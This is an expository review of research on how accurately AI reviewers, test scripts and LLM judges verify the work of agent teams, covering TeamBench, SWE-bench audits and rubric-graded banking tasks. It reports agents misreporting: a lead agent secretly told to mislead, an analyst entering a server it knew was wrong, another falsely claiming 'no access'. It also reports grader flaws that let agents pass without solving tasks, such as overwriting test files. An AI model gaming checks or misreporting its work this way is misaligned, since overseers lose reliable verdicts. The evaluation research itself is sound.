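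On BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP approved 17 of 44 failing solutions and rejected 16 of 30 correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of only 54%. VeriMAP rejects a subtask's output if any check fails, which probably contributed to the false rejections. It averaged about 16 checks per task on this set. If each of 16 independent checks wrongly failed good work 2% of the time, 28% of good work would fail at least one.

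Although the final verdicts were poor, VeriMAP solved 12 percentage points more of these tasks than the team with the general reviewer. Much of the gain seems to come from the new plans made after rejections, which raised VeriMAP's accuracy from 31.1% to 40.5%. The other team gained nothing from new plans, as one would expect given that its reviewer rejected almost nothing and so rarely prompted one.

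One of the competition problems shows how a specific check can catch an error that a general reviewer misses. The problem asks whether some value of x is never a solution of (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. The executor solved for a and looked for values of x that made the denominator zero, which gave 2 and −2. But at x = −2 the numerator is also zero and the equation holds for every a, so only 2 is correct. The general reviewer approved both values. VeriMAP's planner had written a later step that substituted candidate values into the original expression, with a Python assertion on the result. The assertion failed for −2, and the executor corrected its answer.

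This example was chosen for the paper to illustrate its method. VeriMAP ran about 11 Python checks per competition problem, but in most cases they did not expose the wrong answers that remained. A script applies a check exactly as written, but the planner decides what the check requires. If the planner misreads the problem, its checks may accept the resulting wrong answer.

### Shared models and shared information

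A reviewer that uses the same model as the author of the work has the same training, so it may overlook the same faults. It may also show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output more favourably than that of other models. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) gives some support for the first concern. It tested models as judges of their own attempts and found that models better at the tasks were also better at judging outcomes, with a correlation of 0.63. A model that does a kind of task badly therefore also tends to judge its own attempts at it badly, even though those are the tasks where a team most needs a reviewer.

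TeamBench's results do not show that sharing a model harms a team. Of its 27 teams, the nine that used the same model as Executor and reviewer passed an average of 19.3% of their runs, and the 18 that used different models passed 16.6%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it goes against the expectation that a different model makes a better reviewer. Pass rates test this only indirectly, since they also depend on the runs where the reviewer left no verdict and on what the Executor did after a rejection.

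Showing reviewers an existing verdict has a clearer effect. To audit their scripts, Kim and colleagues asked the same three models to label 285 finished runs as pass or fail. When the models could see the script's verdict, they agreed closely with one another, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Kim and colleagues hid the verdict and repeated the test on the same runs, kappa fell to 0.07, so the models had mostly been copying the script. An Executor's report that all tests pass could influence a reviewer in the same way. A developer can reduce this risk by having the reviewer record its own findings before it sees the Executor's summary.

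Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues found the same reliance on other agents' reports in newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, 2026). They examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations and could not see each other's files, and identified 20 types of failure, four of which concern verification. Agents sometimes redid each other's calculations, but no agent in any run checked another agent's factual claim against a source.

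In one scenario, agents had to find out who won the 2026 football World Cup, which was played after their training data ended. Two agents without internet access each tried to look it up, compared notes and correctly concluded that the team could not answer. In another run, one analyst had access, but its built-in browsing tool refused two requests. The analyst told the lead agent that it could not look anything up, without ever trying the command line, and the run scored zero. In a third run, an analyst with similar access fetched the result through the command line. A false report of "no access" can become the whole team's view because nobody repeats the attempt.

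Shekkizhar and colleagues also describe a lead agent that filed an answer because other agents on its team had quoted four news sources that agreed, though it had opened none of the sources itself. The answer was correct, so this was not a false acceptance, but the lead agent's approval added no evidence beyond the other agents' reports. Agents tested such claims only where the procedure required it, for example with an automatic comparison that failed a round when two outputs differed by too much. The researchers relied on automated tagging, with human checks of the most important cases, and claim to show which failures occur, not how often.

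### Several reviewers

A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose that each of two reviewers approves failing work with probability f, and that the team needs both approvals. The probability that failing work gets through is

f² + ρ × f × (1 − f)

where ρ is the correlation between their verdicts on failing work. With TeamBench's pooled f of 0.494, the result is 24% for independent reviewers (ρ = 0), 37% for a correlation of 0.5, and still 49% if the second reviewer always repeats the first. The cost is that either reviewer can now block good work. With independent reviewers, the false rejection rate would rise from 6.6% to 12.7%.

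By contrast, a majority vote among three reviewers with the same rates and independent verdicts would cut false rejections to about 1% but leave false acceptances at 49%, because a vote barely changes a rate that is already close to one half. If all three were as lenient as Gemini-3 Flash, which approved 77% of failing work, a majority vote would raise false acceptances to 87%. A team that wants fewer false acceptances from lenient reviewers therefore has to require more than a simple majority.

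Kim and colleagues' audit suggests that models from different companies don't simply repeat each other's verdicts when they judge without the script's verdict. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. These figures combine verdicts on good and failing work, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) also found less convergence among different models in 120 simulated policy debates. In its child-welfare scenario, the share of evaluators' first choices going to a single option fell from 70.9% to 46.1% when each evaluator ran on a different small model. The debates had no correct answer, so this drop shows more varied opinions but not necessarily fewer errors.

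### A lenient default

TeamBench's reviewers were told to pass work only if it met every requirement, but they still approved half of the failing work, so a strict instruction is evidently not enough. The audit of the 285 runs shows that a model's leniency also varies with the setting. With the script's verdict hidden, Haiku 4.5 passed 11% of the runs and GPT-5.4 Mini passed 10%, while the script passed 14%. Their published agreement with the script implies that they approved about 8% and 7% of the failing runs, compared with 60% and 36% when they were reviewers in teams.

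The same figures imply that the two stricter models also rejected about three quarters of the runs that the script passed, so their balanced accuracy was about 58%, lower than in the team role. Guo and colleagues' attempt to make lenient reviewers stricter had the same problem. Gemini-3 Flash remained lenient and labelled 53% of the runs as passes, so it must have approved at least 45% of the failing ones. The audit used different tasks from the team experiment and showed the models different material, so it does not reveal why two of them were so much stricter.

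In Shen and colleagues' study, all three models approved fewer wrong patches at higher effort settings. Opus 5.5 did so without rejecting more correct patches, while the other two rejected a few more. More work before the verdict thus seems to have helped the reviewers tell good patches from bad ones, at least up to a point.

Some reviewers find a fault and still approve the work, like the evaluator in Anthropic's early runs that explained away real faults. Shekkizhar and colleagues call a similar failure "detection without consequence". In one of their security scenarios, an analyst agent worked out that an attacker had compromised a server named vpn-gw-2. It told the lead agent that the team had isolated the wrong server, vpn-gw-1, but the lead, which had secret instructions to mislead, refused to change course. The analyst then described the right server in the text of its report but entered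 the wrong one in the field for the isolated server.

A developer can make rejection automatic for a reviewer like this, which doesn't need better evidence. Any criterion the reviewer marks as unmet then fails the work, regardless of the reviewer's overall opinion. Anthropic's threshold for each criterion and VeriMAP's rule that one failed check fails the subtask both work this way. Under both, every mistaken objection also causes a false rejection, so the individual criteria need to be reliable.

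People who supervise agents can be equally quick to approve. In 17 sessions, Kim and colleagues paired one person with two agents. The median session took three minutes and two explicit actions. The participants certified the work as passing in 16 sessions, but the script later passed only four. As with the all-human teams, the true number may be higher.

### Checks on intermediate steps

Checking each step could in principle stop an error before other agents build on it. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six existing designs for agent teams. At each step, the team wrote three possible continuations and a checker picked the best one. In one version a step was a single agent's contribution, and in the other it was a full round of teamwork. The tasks were competition mathematics problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and GAIA questions that require looking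 up information.

The checker was either a language-model judge or one of two smaller models trained to output a score. The reward model scores finished answers, and the process reward model scores individual steps. All of them ranked the candidates and never rejected any, so the experiment measures whether step checks help the team but doesn't measure how often a checker approves failing work.

The language-model judge raised the average score in 29 of 36 combinations of team design, task set and checking interval, the reward model in 22, and the process reward model in 16. The average gain with the judge was four points. The effect varied widely in size and direction between designs. In a design where agents debate their answers, having the judge choose after every contribution raised the AIME 2024 score from 74% to 81%, but having it choose after every round lowered the AIME 2025 score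 from 62% to 53%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can produce differences of this size.

The average is somewhat more favorable to step checks than the paper's conclusion that they do not consistently help. However, the checked teams wrote three continuations at each step and the unchecked teams only one. A fairer comparison would give the unchecked teams the same amount of compute, for instance for three full attempts and a vote.

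Venkataramani and colleagues also report that step checks mainly made teams more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time, and rarely helped with problems they could not solve. This is expected, because the checker chooses among three continuations and can't pick a good one if all three are bad.

In the same experiment, the agents and the main judge both ran on GPT-5-Mini. With choices after every contribution, the average score over all designs and tasks was 47.0% without a judge and 51.8% with this one. It was 52.6% with FARE-20B, a smaller model trained specifically to verify answers, and 49.9% with the older GPT-4o-mini. The judge that shared the agents' model was thus nearly as useful as the specialist. All three judges descend from OpenAI models, so these results are only weak evidence about judges with an entirely different background.

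For single agents, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. Its checker scored several candidate actions at each step of customer-service and command-line tasks, and the agents' pass rates rose steadily as the number of candidates grew from one to nine. This is consistent with the mixed results for teams, because a team's record combines the contributions of several agents instead of showing one agent's work.

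Whether checking each step helps also depends on the task. On mathematics and coding tasks in *To Mix or To Merge*, models that checked their own steps did better than models that judged only the outcome, but they did much worse on tests of instruction following. A wrong step in a proof usually spoils the result, but a model can plan correctly and still exceed a word limit, for example, so a reviewer has to measure the text itself.

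### Retries until the reviewer approves

Many teams try again when a reviewer rejects their work. This would eventually produce a correct result for every task the team can solve if the reviewer were perfect, but each new attempt also gives an imperfect reviewer another chance to approve failing work.

Let g be the share of attempts that are correct, s the share of correct work that the reviewer approves, and f its false acceptance rate. If the attempts are independent and the team continues until one is approved, the share of tasks that end with correct work is

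g × s / (g × s + (1 − g) × f)

This is the share of approvals that are correct, since the team stops at the first approval. With TeamBench's pooled rates (g = 28.2%, s = 93.4% and f = 49.4%), it is 42.6%. Retries can raise the share of correct results from 28% to at most 43%, however many attempts the team makes. The next table shows how quickly the share approaches that ceiling.

| Attempts allowed | Ends with correct work approved | Ends with failing work approved | Ends without an approval |
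|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 35.5% | 38.2% |
| 2 | 36.4% | 49.0% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 40.2% | 54.2% | 5.6% |
| No limit | 42.6% | 57.4% | 0% |

Most of the gain comes from the second attempt. Over the same range, the share of tasks that end with approved but failing work rises from 35.5% to 57.4%. After a single attempt, 38% of tasks end in a rejection, which warns the user. With unlimited retries, every task ends in an approval, so the user gets no warning.

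Real attempts at the same task are not independent, which lowers the ceiling further. Suppose a team succeeds on 56% of its attempts at half of its tasks and never solves the other half. Its average success rate per attempt is still 28%, but unlimited retries give correct results on only about 35% of all tasks. On the tasks it can't solve, the team retries until the reviewer approves a failure.

The calculation assumes that the second attempt is no better than the first. A reviewer that identifies the fault can raise the second attempt's chance of success, as VeriMAP's error messages appear to have done on the programming tasks, and the team can then exceed the 43%. Misguided feedback can lower that chance, as with the Django patch.

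Retries also change which of the reviewer's errors matters more. A stricter reviewer might reject half of the correct work but approve only 10% of the failing work. With the same team and unlimited retries, 66% of tasks would end in correct work, compared with 43% under TeamBench's average reviewer. The team would need an average of 4.7 attempts per task instead of 1.6. If a team can make more attempts, a reviewer that is too strict may therefore be better than one that is too lenient, provided it rejects failing work more often than correct work.

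## How far can the script or the human auditor be trusted as the standard?

Scripts and human auditors both make mistakes, and every mistake distorts the false acceptance rate. If a script rejects correct work and a reviewer rightly approves it, the evaluator records a false acceptance. If a tenth of the script's rejections in TeamBench's role-mixing experiment were wrong, the reviewers' true rate would be about 44% instead of 49%, and if three tenths were wrong, about 30%. Scripts also accept bad work, which can hide false acceptances. People who review in a hurry approve almost everything.

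### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of faulty tests. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%).

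The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that requires details missing from the description. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem fails if its function has a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests cover behaviour that is not part of the described task. The tests for one fix to SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a change that resolved three bugs, but the description covers only one of them.

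The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI selected because a strong model often failed them, and these are the most likely to have faulty tests. If the other 362 problems had no such flaws, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82 of 500, or 16%. The actual share could be higher, since a model can pass a faulty test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the name from Django's release notes.

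OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

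This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so the estimate leaves out any flaws that the filter missed. But the engineers saw only tasks that had already been flagged, which may have made them more likely to find fault.

"Broken" tasks also include those with weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. The best model passes 80.3% of the tasks and fails about 144, so if about 219 are broken, it must pass at least 75 of them. The 30% is therefore not the share of correct work that the tests reject.

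Datacurve, the company behind the competing benchmark DeepSWE, tried to measure that share. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and compared the test results with a language-model judge's verdicts. The tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. The random draw is an advantage over OpenAI's audits, but the standard was a language model, which may be lenient in the same way as other AI reviewers. The same method gave Datacurve's own benchmark error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%, respectively.

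### Graders for office tasks

A script that grades a spreadsheet or a memo usually compares it with an expected answer, which leaves more room for error than testing code by running it. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined grading scripts for tasks that agents do on a computer's desktop. They used 38 finance, legal and engineering tasks from the training data of their own company, Scale AI, along with tasks from OSWorld 2.0. They don't say how they picked the tasks, so their findings show what can go wrong but not how often.

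One OSWorld 2.0 task asks an agent to schedule a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that succeeds by a slightly different route, or with slightly different timing or format, gets zero, the same as an agent that never tried. In another task, the agent must find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files, and the script compares the result with a reference file once. On the public leaderboard, one of the strongest models scored 0 on this task and two weaker ones scored 1. Shi and colleagues treat this as a ranking error, but the stronger model may have made a mistake that the weaker ones avoided.

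Shi and colleagues' clearest experiment tested for the opposite error, accepting bad work. Coding models had written 603 grading scripts, all of which gave full marks to a reference answer. For 38 tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document, which would make it worthless to a client. None of the 38 scripts failed the document, and 25 still gave it full marks. In the other 13 cases, one of the checks caught the error, but the total score fell by only between 0.4% and 10.7%.

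The scoring rule explains 13 of these 38 misses. Those 13 scripts would have rejected the document if they had required every check to pass, as TeamBench's binary score does. The other 25 had no check that could detect the wrong number, so changing the pass mark would not have helped. All 38 had passed the usual trial with a reference answer, which tests only whether a script accepts one good solution.

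### Tests that accept bad work

When a script passes faulty work, an evaluator who relies on the script credits a reviewer that misses the fault with a correct approval and records a false rejection for a reviewer that finds it.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how often this could happen on SWE-bench Verified. They took the 11,041 patches from the leaderboard's top 30 agents that had passed the benchmark's tests, then strengthened the tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for code around the official fix that the existing tests never ran. Next, it wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and Yu and colleagues added tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place.

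One problem asks for a new way of passing the database password to PostgreSQL in Django. The password must be passed as text, and the official fix converts it. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though they fail when the password is stored as a number.

The stronger tests may require too much. Yu and colleagues loosened tests that were tied to the official fix, and used votes by three language models to identify correct alternatives. Even so, a developer could argue that nobody asked for numeric passwords, which would make the test for them the kind that OpenAI found in 18.8% of the problems it audited. Opus 5.5's output contains the same objection to most of the "wrong" labels that Shen and colleagues took from this test set. Some of the 19.8% may therefore be correct under a literal reading of the reports.

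METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used human judgement as the standard instead. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a software project) from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the 500 problems. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

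METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. To allow for such differences of opinion, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that had passed the tests. The adjustment reduced the average gap between the models' test scores and their lower merge rates from 35 percentage points to 24.

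METR's figure is a better guide to how much work remains before a patch is usable than to how often the tests are wrong about its function. It doesn't show that the tests accept incorrect work half of the time, because maintainers also reject patches for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions. A reviewer told to check the requirements would rightly approve such patches. The maintainers couldn't run tests during the review, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism.

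METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. OpenAI's much higher figure of 59.4% may reflect its choice of problems that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR's patches came from a pilot and a later spot check. Neither sample was random, so the two figures don't settle the overall share, which may lie between them.

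Grading errors are common outside software repair as well. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, selected ten benchmarks from 17 that leading AI companies used or that had won conference awards, favoring popular ones with open code. They used a checklist to assess each benchmark for task validity, meaning that an agent can succeed only if it has the skill being tested, and outcome validity, meaning that the grader's result matches real success. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

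| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | On requests meant to be impossible, leaving the database unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Overstates the share of correct code by 31 points |
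| OSWorld (Chrome browser tasks) | Checks rely on websites that have since changed | Understates an agent's score by 28 points |

A deterministic script can still measure the wrong thing. On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Zhu and colleagues found another case in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The script only checked the database's log for the pause command, `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request. This flaw alone inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

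### TeamBench's audit of its scripts

Kim and colleagues tested the scripts for the 90 leaderboard tasks in three ways. First, they looked for a known solution that each script accepts. They found one for 58 tasks, in every case the finished files from an earlier agent run. This shows that those 58 scripts can be satisfied, but the test is partly circular. The solutions are considered correct because the scripts accepted them, so a script that is too weak would pass easily.

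Mutation testing, the second method, addresses that weakness. Kim and colleagues planted small faults in a passing solution, such as a swapped operator or a deleted function body, and counted how many the script caught. Only nine tasks were eligible, so about 50 of the audited tasks qualified without this evidence. A script had to catch more than half of the faults to pass, and could therefore miss nearly half. Scripts passed on seven of the nine tasks, and on four of those they caught more than 70% of the faults.

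The third test was whether a task separates the models. Kim and colleagues required a gap of at least ten percentage points between the highest and lowest pass rates, and 58 tasks met this requirement. The test removes any task that every model fails, whether the script is broken or the task is just hard.

Fifty-seven tasks passed the audit. Of the 33 that did not, 11 had at least one run that scored 0.9 or more but no run that passed. These 11 are the most likely to have a check that rejects correct work, although their runs may also have failed because the last requirement was the hardest.

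In the role-mixing runs, the reviewers' false acceptance rate was 38.7% on audited tasks and 49.4% on all tasks, so it must have been above 49.4% on the tasks that failed the audit. Wrong rejections by the unaudited scripts could explain this difference. It could also arise because the audit favours tasks that some agent has solved, and reviewers may find faults more easily in work on those tasks. The 38.7% also comes from only part of a 25-task experiment, so a few unusual tasks could change it considerably.

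### How script errors change the measured rate

The effect of wrong rejections can be calculated. Let F be the measured false acceptance rate, e the share of the script's rejections that are really correct work, and s the share of correct work that reviewers approve. The approvals behind F then come partly from failing work and partly from correct work, so

true false acceptance rate = (F − e × s) / (1 − e)

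In TeamBench's experiment, F is 49.4% and s is 93.4%. If e were 0.1, about 78 of the 778 rejected submissions would be correct, and the reviewers would have approved about 73 of those. They would also have approved about 311 of the roughly 700 submissions that really fail, or 44%.

The next table repeats the calculation with each reviewer's own approval rates. The last column gives the share of all correct work that the scripts would have to reject to produce that value of e, if everything they accept is correct.

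| e | GPT-5.4 Mini | Haiku 4.5 | Gemini-3 Flash | All three | Correct work rejected by the script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 60% | 77% | 49% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 56% | 77% | 44% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 43% | 75% | 30% | 43% |
| Value of e at which the true rate is zero | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 57% (all three) |

Script errors could explain the whole pooled rate only if e, the share of script rejections that were wrong, were about 0.53. The scripts would then have rejected about 411 correct submissions and accepted only 305. None of the audits suggests errors on that scale. If TeamBench's scripts rejected 24% of correct work, as Datacurve found for SWE-bench Pro, e would be about 0.12 and the true rate 43%. If the lower rate on audited tasks were due entirely to better scripts, e would be about 0.2 for the full set.

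Errors in the script matter most for good reviewers. Gemini-3 Flash approved correct and failing work at nearly the same rate, so relabelling some submissions barely changes its false acceptance rate. GPT-5.4 Mini was much better at telling them apart, and its rate falls from 36% to 10% if 30% of the work the script rejected was actually correct (e = 0.3). A perfect reviewer would approve all of that correct work, so its measured false acceptance rate would be e.

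The problem also grows as agents improve. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's tasks have tests that reject every solution, and an agent correctly solves the same share of these tasks as of the others. If that share is 40%, about 10% of the agent's rejected work is correct. If it is 90%, 59% of the rejected work is correct, because most of the rejections then come from faulty tests. TeamBench's teams passed fewer than one run in five, which puts them closer to the first case. An evaluator who tests a reviewer on the rejected work of a much stronger agent may be measuring mostly the script's errors.

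All of these figures depend on the assumption that reviewers approve correct work that the standard wrongly rejected as often as they approve other correct work. They may approve less of it if it looks unusual, for example because it solves the problem in an unexpected way, and the correction would then be smaller.

The script can also accept faulty work, which makes the measured false acceptance rate too low. If 20% of TeamBench's 305 passing submissions were wrong, roughly the share in the study by Yu and colleagues, there would be 61 more failing submissions. At the usual approval rate, the reviewers would have approved 57 of them, raising the false acceptance rate from 49% to 53%. The change is small because only a small share of submissions passed. But in Shen and colleagues' study, all 90 patches had passed the ordinary tests, so an evaluator who trusted those tests would have found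 no false acceptances.

### Quick approval and careful labelling

People can correct a script's errors, but only if they examine the work properly. In TeamBench's pilot, human reviewers working in teams of three approved all 11 submissions, but none of the submissions passed every check when Kim and colleagues later ran the script.

Some of that work may have been sound, since the re-run could not fully reproduce one test. Four of the submissions scored at least 0.86, and several failed only one test. But even if all four were correct, the reviewers still approved the other seven. They rejected nothing, so their false acceptance rate is 100% unless every submission was sound.

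When asked what had most affected the outcome, participants named time pressure in 17 of 32 survey responses and missed verification in only four. They rated the reviewer's contribution at 3.75 out of 5, about the same as the other roles, although reviewers sent the fewest messages, a median of five per session compared with ten for Executors. The pilot involved only nine people across the 11 team sessions, so it is weak evidence of how often human reviewers in general approve failing work. But it does show that a person's approval is not enough to make a verdict a reference standard.

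The reviewers in the pilot judged their own team's work at the end of a session that typically lasted 26 minutes. OpenAI, by contrast, trained the engineers in its SWE-bench Pro audit on the types of flaw to look for, and each of them formed an opinion from the task, the tests and the official fix before reading the automated analysis. This order matters because TeamBench's model auditors mostly copied the script's verdict when they could see it. Five engineers labelled each task and passed disagreements and uncertain cases on for further review. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

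But even careful experts disagree. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about 15 of the 47 human patches that their own projects had accepted. They rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way to being ready, so the disagreement was largely about the last details. An evaluator who used one maintainer's decision as the standard would have failed about a third of acceptable work.

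Adding reviewers reduces this noise, but slowly. If each one wrongly rejects acceptable work 32% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three does so 24% of the time and a majority of five 19%. Voting helps even less when the reviewers share a stricter standard for acceptable work. The evaluator then has to write down the criteria before labelling starts and have someone decide disputed cases by them.

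SWE-bench Verified had three expert reviews per problem from the start, and OpenAI's later audit still found 82 flawed problems. The engineers in the audit could concentrate on the problems that a capable model kept failing. An evaluator can check a reviewer in a similar way, by sending experts the submissions on which the reviewer and the script disagree. TeamBench has 384 such submissions in its apparent false acceptances, but no expert has labelled them. Kim and colleagues plan to include a subset of tasks with expert-settled labels in a later release, which would allow a direct estimate of e.

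## How accurate are LLM judges that score agent work from outside the team?

In a 2026 test on investment-banking work, four judges contradicted expert labels on 9% to 19% of the criteria they graded. The three whose errors can be separated by type passed 12% to 36% of the criteria experts marked as unmet. On web tasks in 2025, about three in ten of the best judge's approvals were wrong. A judge's average score can be right even when many of its verdicts are wrong, because false acceptances and false rejections can cancel out.

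### Bankers' labels as the standard

A judge of office work usually applies a rubric, a list of criteria that the work either meets or doesn't, such as whether a valuation is within 5% of $102.1 billion. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BankerVerifierBench, a dataset for measuring how well judges do this. Its 24 tasks were drawn at random from BankerToolBench, a set of 100 jobs for junior investment bankers, such as valuing a company or modelling a buyout. Each job takes a banker five hours on average. An agent did each task once and produced spreadsheets, slides and documents. Half the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and half on GLM-5, so that the dataset's labels wouldn't reflect one model's typical mistakes. The rubrics have 67 to 128 criteria per task and 2,464 in total.

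Two practising bankers independently checked every criterion in the original files. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected other labels. In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria are met.

The bankers' disagreements show roughly the highest accuracy to expect from a judge. If the senior reviewer sided with each banker equally often and changed nothing else, each banker was wrong on about 4% of the criteria.

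A judge that always answered "met" would be right 66.3% of the time. Dücker and colleagues therefore compare judges by their F1 score on the unmet criteria. It combines precision, the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of the unmet criteria that the judge finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall on unmet criteria is 100% minus the false acceptance rate. The judge that always answers "met" finds no unmet criteria, so its F1 is zero. F1 also depends on the share of criteria that are unmet. A judge that always answers "unmet" scores 0.504 on BankerVerifierBench and 0.747 on Dücker and colleagues' second dataset, where 59.6% of the criteria are unmet. F1 scores from the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

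### Four judges and the evidence they see

Dücker and colleagues tested three existing open-source judges and one of their own, Gandalf. The judges differ mainly in how much of the finished work they can inspect.

| Judge | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The agent's transcript, with every tool call and its output, but not the files | One model call per criterion |
| Archipelago | A list of what changed in the file system and the text extracted from changed documents | One model call per criterion |
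| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, read with the judge's own tools | A planned sequence of steps, such as finding and reading a file |
| Gandalf | A copy of the agent's workspace, the transcript and the data tools that the agent used | An agent that decides which files to open and what code to run |

The second dataset, OpenClaw, has 396 criteria from 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar or coordinating with contacts. Its criteria often concern what happened, such as whether the agent sent a message, rather than what a document contains. The dataset is internal, so other researchers can't repeat that part of the test.

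The next table shows the results when every judge uses Gemini 3 Flash. The false acceptance and false rejection rates are calculated from the published error counts, which are averages over three passes through each dataset.

| Judge | Banking: wrong verdicts | Unmet criteria accepted | Met criteria rejected | OpenClaw: wrong verdicts | Unmet criteria accepted | Met criteria rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
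| Gandalf | 9.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | 11.8% | 9.6% | 21.8% | 2.5% | 50.2% |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | – | – | 7.6% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | 35.6% | 9.7% | 19.8% | 20.6% | 18.6% |

On the banking tasks, only Agent-as-a-Judge clearly accepted more unmet criteria than Gandalf. Archipelago accepted slightly fewer, but the difference could be due to chance. AutoRubric did not differ measurably from Gandalf on either type of error.

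Archipelago's results changed most between the datasets. Extracted text contains most of what a judge needs to check a valuation, but it may not show that an agent sent a message or booked a table. On OpenClaw, Archipelago rejected half of the criteria that the agents had met, probably because it found no evidence of the actions. By contrast, the code reviewers in Guo and colleagues' study accepted almost everything when they saw only the patch. Evaluators therefore need to test how a judge treats missing evidence for each kind of task.

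On OpenClaw, Archipelago has a slightly higher F1 than Agent-as-a-Judge (0.842 vs. 0.827), although it made more wrong verdicts and has lower balanced accuracy (74% vs. 80%). A judge that rejects too much loses little F1 when most of the criteria are unmet.

More access to the files did not make every check easy. AutoRubric, which never opens a file, was wrong on only 5.9% of the criteria about single figures taken from the instructions or source data, since the transcript shows which value the agent wrote. Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of them. On fonts, layout and other presentation criteria, AutoRubric was wrong 17.0% of the time and Gandalf 16.1%, even though Gandalf could open the slides. When the criteria required tracing a value from one sheet or file to another, three of the judges were wrong 14% to 15% of the time and Agent-as-a-Judge 29%.

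The transcript was the most expensive evidence. AutoRubric resends the whole transcript for every criterion, so one pass over the 24 banking tasks cost $80.92, compared with $9.81 for Gandalf. Running the agents on the tasks cost $14.36.

Gandalf had an advantage because its makers also built the benchmark and derived Gandalf's design principles from an earlier version of the same rubrics. But a comparison with RewardKit, a judge developed separately at about the same time, makes special tuning a less likely explanation for Gandalf's results. RewardKit also works as an agent inside the task's environment. With the same four OpenAI models, the two judges' F1 scores on the banking tasks differed by at most 0.012, and RewardKit was 24% to 44% cheaper. Dücker and colleagues attribute most of both judges' accuracy to the approach the judges share.

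### Verdicts on criteria and verdicts on whole tasks

Gandalf's false acceptance rate of 13.8% is not directly comparable to the 49.4% of TeamBench's reviewers because the two rates have different denominators. TeamBench's reviewers gave one verdict on each whole submission, while Gandalf gives one on each criterion. A submission with three unmet criteria fails the standard, and a judge that wrongly passes each unmet criterion 13.8% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all three only 0.3% of the time.

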